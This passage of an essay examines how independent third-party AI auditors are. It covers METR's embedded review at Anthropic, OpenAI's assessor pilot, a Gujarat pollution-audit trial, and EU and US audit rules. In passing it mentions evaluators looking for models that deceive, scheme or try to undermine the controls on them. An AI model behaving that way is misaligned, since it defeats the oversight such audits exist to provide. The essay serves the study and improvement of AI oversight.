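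METR is more financially independent. It depends mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give it extensive free use of their models, which would be expensive to replace. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic this autumn was still an audit in the ordinary sense, because outsiders were checking what the company said about itself.

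### METR at Anthropic

METR's task was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, without pay from Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

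Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

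METR published its report on 5 November, a week after finishing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly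 how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

Despite the hospitality, METR disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a good sign, although a disagreement over a threshold is a fairly mild test of independence. Nobody knows yet what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a training run.

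On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied a week later that the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

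Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can check their work. If a report contains little more than a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors could. The Anthropic report, published six weeks later, fell well short of that ideal.

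### Four assessors at OpenAI

After Amodei's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

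Transluce agrees that its access falls short of an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review the company's tests for problems such as deception. They can see a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many old transcripts, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should at least embarrass OpenAI if it refuses unreasonably.

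Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can bring disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Its members can therefore see whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, but they also belong to the organisation being assessed.

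Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes. But if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and there is no document to prove it, the public will hear about it only with OpenAI's agreement. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

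Apollo Research accepted less access than it had wanted two months earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for access equivalent to an employee's, and argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire will publish some findings and may well make the models safer, but its role is closer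 to a consultant's than an auditor's.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy, because publishing that would not help attackers.

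| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access; the first assessment covered AI's effect on the pace of research | Selected parts of OpenAI's work, different for each assessor |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first assessment; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs; METR takes no company money |
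| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but under Apollo's terms not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Delay | METR published a week after finishing | OpenAI can ask for time, including time to fix problems |
| Right to publish | No veto; METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Assessors write their own reports; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

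Anthropic has offered broader access, while OpenAI has agreed to clearer rules for handling disagreements with auditors. In both cases the auditors can tell the public a good deal about the limits on their work, which is an improvement on the silence around most earlier tests. But either company could decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

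The best evidence on whether this kind of dependence distorts audits comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Gujarat already certified the auditors and capped how many factories each could audit, but each factory still chose and paid its own auditor.

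The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new system with three main changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund; and
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks. The remaining factories kept the old system.

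Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory didn't choose and pay them. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives, and certifying the auditors had not prevented them.

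The factories' pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other group, but the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. The trial introduced the three changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

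AI auditors face a similar temptation when a company chooses and pays them. METR and Transluce don't take payment from the companies they evaluate, but those companies still choose their evaluators. An evaluator's reputation, influence and future research may depend on access, so losing it can hurt even an organisation that charges no fee.

Copying the trial would be difficult because random assignment requires enough competent auditors to choose from, and only a handful of organisations can currently examine a frontier company. Several have worked with the same developers for years. Apollo, for example, had already helped OpenAI test its methods for preventing models from scheming. A draw would also have to exclude any auditor with a serious conflict of interest, which could leave only one or two candidates.

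Back-checking works better with many audits. If an overseer repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor who softens ten reports has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. But an auditor with a single large client has an 80% chance of escaping in any one year. With so few companies, the overseer would probably have to repeat every important audit, or at least its central tests.

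Some AI findings would also be hard to repeat. A second team can put the same questions to the medical assistant, or draw another sample of its logs, and compare the rates of dangerous advice. A judgement that a company's overall risk is low is much harder to check, because two honest experts can read the same evidence differently. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR team that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Auditors could make back-checks easier by keeping their test questions, settings and raw results where a second auditor can find them.

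Finally, the factories had a regulator that could punish them, and honest reports would probably have changed less without one. The Gujarat trial is therefore strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but only weak evidence about how much safer AI would become if companies stopped doing this.

### Hiring tools and platforms

Nobody checks whether the audits required by New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, take place. The city's rules bar an auditor from working for the employer or the hiring tool's vendor, having a financial interest in either, or having helped to develop or use the tool. The client can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

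In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found published audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. An employer that dislikes its audit results can decide that the law does not cover its tool and so never required the audit.

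*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the reviewers made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. Even if the law's independence rules were adequate, they were unlikely to have much effect with enforcement this weak.

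Auditors are in a much stronger position under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines. These companies must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not try to influence its work. The auditor cannot sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and its fee cannot depend on the result. After ten years the company has to find a new auditor. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

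The first reports, published in late 2024, were more critical than the Gujarat results might suggest. Several large platforms received a negative overall opinion, which requires only one negative conclusion on any of the company's duties. Auditors with a legal right to information seem willing to criticise the companies that pay them, at least on specific duties such as handling complaints.

Auditors were more cautious on difficult questions. Some disclaimed an opinion, meaning they declined to reach a conclusion, on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The public therefore learned least about some of the most serious disputes. Where the law was vague, auditors sometimes used the platform's own interpretation of a duty as the standard for judging it.

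The act handles confidential material better than the embedded arrangements do. A platform can remove such material from the published report, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full version and the reasons for the cuts. If similar rules had applied to METR's work at Anthropic, a public authority could have read the evidence that the Commons committee did not get. ChatGPT's first audit, due within a year of January 2027, will test these rules. It will cover OpenAI's duties as a search engine provider, so it may reveal little about how the company trains its models.

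### Who should appoint and pay

The simplest remedy, suggested by Stein and colleagues, is for a public authority to appoint the auditor and the industry to pay. The EU's rules for some high-risk products and British financial regulation already allow this. A similar system for frontier models would work with a small pool of auditors, because the authority could choose them case by case instead of drawing lots.

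Public money creates dependence too. METR receives donations from the UK's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office, which would make it awkward for METR to criticise either body's work. But a mixture of donors, governments and levies is still safer than one client, because an auditor that offends one funder still has income from the others.

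Payment reform would leave the company in control of access. A contract could fix the auditor's access for several years and let the company end it only for a serious breach, such as a leak. An outside arbitrator would decide whether a breach had occurred. This would be a much weaker guarantee than a law, but companies could sign such a contract now. The proposed "auditor of auditors" could then carry out the back-checks.

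Companies can also give up some control by taking part in joint reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. Each developer approved what METR could disclose about it, but METR wrote the public report. Readers would notice if one developer dropped out of the next edition while its rivals stayed, so it would be harder to present the withdrawal as routine.

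### Jobs, side business and the AI Office's scores

An evaluator who plans to apply for a job at OpenAI has a reason to judge the company leniently. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between assessing the company and working for it. American accounting law offers a precedent. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm cannot audit that client for a year. A longer or broader ban for AI evaluators would offer more protection but might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

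Other business with a company can corrupt an auditor as much as a job offer can. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, so a strict audit could have cost it more than the audit fee. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. One evaluator it names is the consultancy Accenture, which also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture may do careful work, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that a university or a non-profit would not have.

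The EU's AI Office is trying to measure such ties. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A score could make the Code of Practice's promise of independent evaluators more specific, since developers otherwise interpret it for themselves.

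Any such score would be hard to apply to embedded teams. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so it should score well on financial independence. But its staff will use OpenAI's devices on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. These arrangements protect secrets but also give OpenAI some influence over the team's operations. A single total could hide that influence, so separate scores for money, management and working conditions would be more informative.

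The 19 organisations at the workshop included experts of the kind the office would score. These experts know the work best, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

### The new American audits

Two American initiatives will soon increase the demand for auditors. Under one of them, the White House accord, the six companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire theirs. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from an inspection of the whole company to a short test of one model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to meet the commitment. If the pilot is enough, the accord does not require companies to give auditors access similar to an employee's, and a company could keep them away from its internal models or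 forbid them to publish the results.

The timetable is also odd, because the companies will choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which those auditors will presumably check. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the standards are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors have to be in place.

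An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company covered by the law cannot respond to a bad report by giving up audits, as it could if they were voluntary. It could still look for a more lenient auditor if it is allowed to choose.

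The Illinois audits will reveal more if auditors can insist on seeing unredacted records and internal models and on interviewing staff. An auditor who receives only the safety documents a company has prepared can check whether they are complete and consistent, but not whether anyone followed them. The European platform audits suggest that a clear right to information makes auditors bolder, even when the company they audit is paying them. New York's experience suggests that Illinois will also need someone to check that the audits happen.
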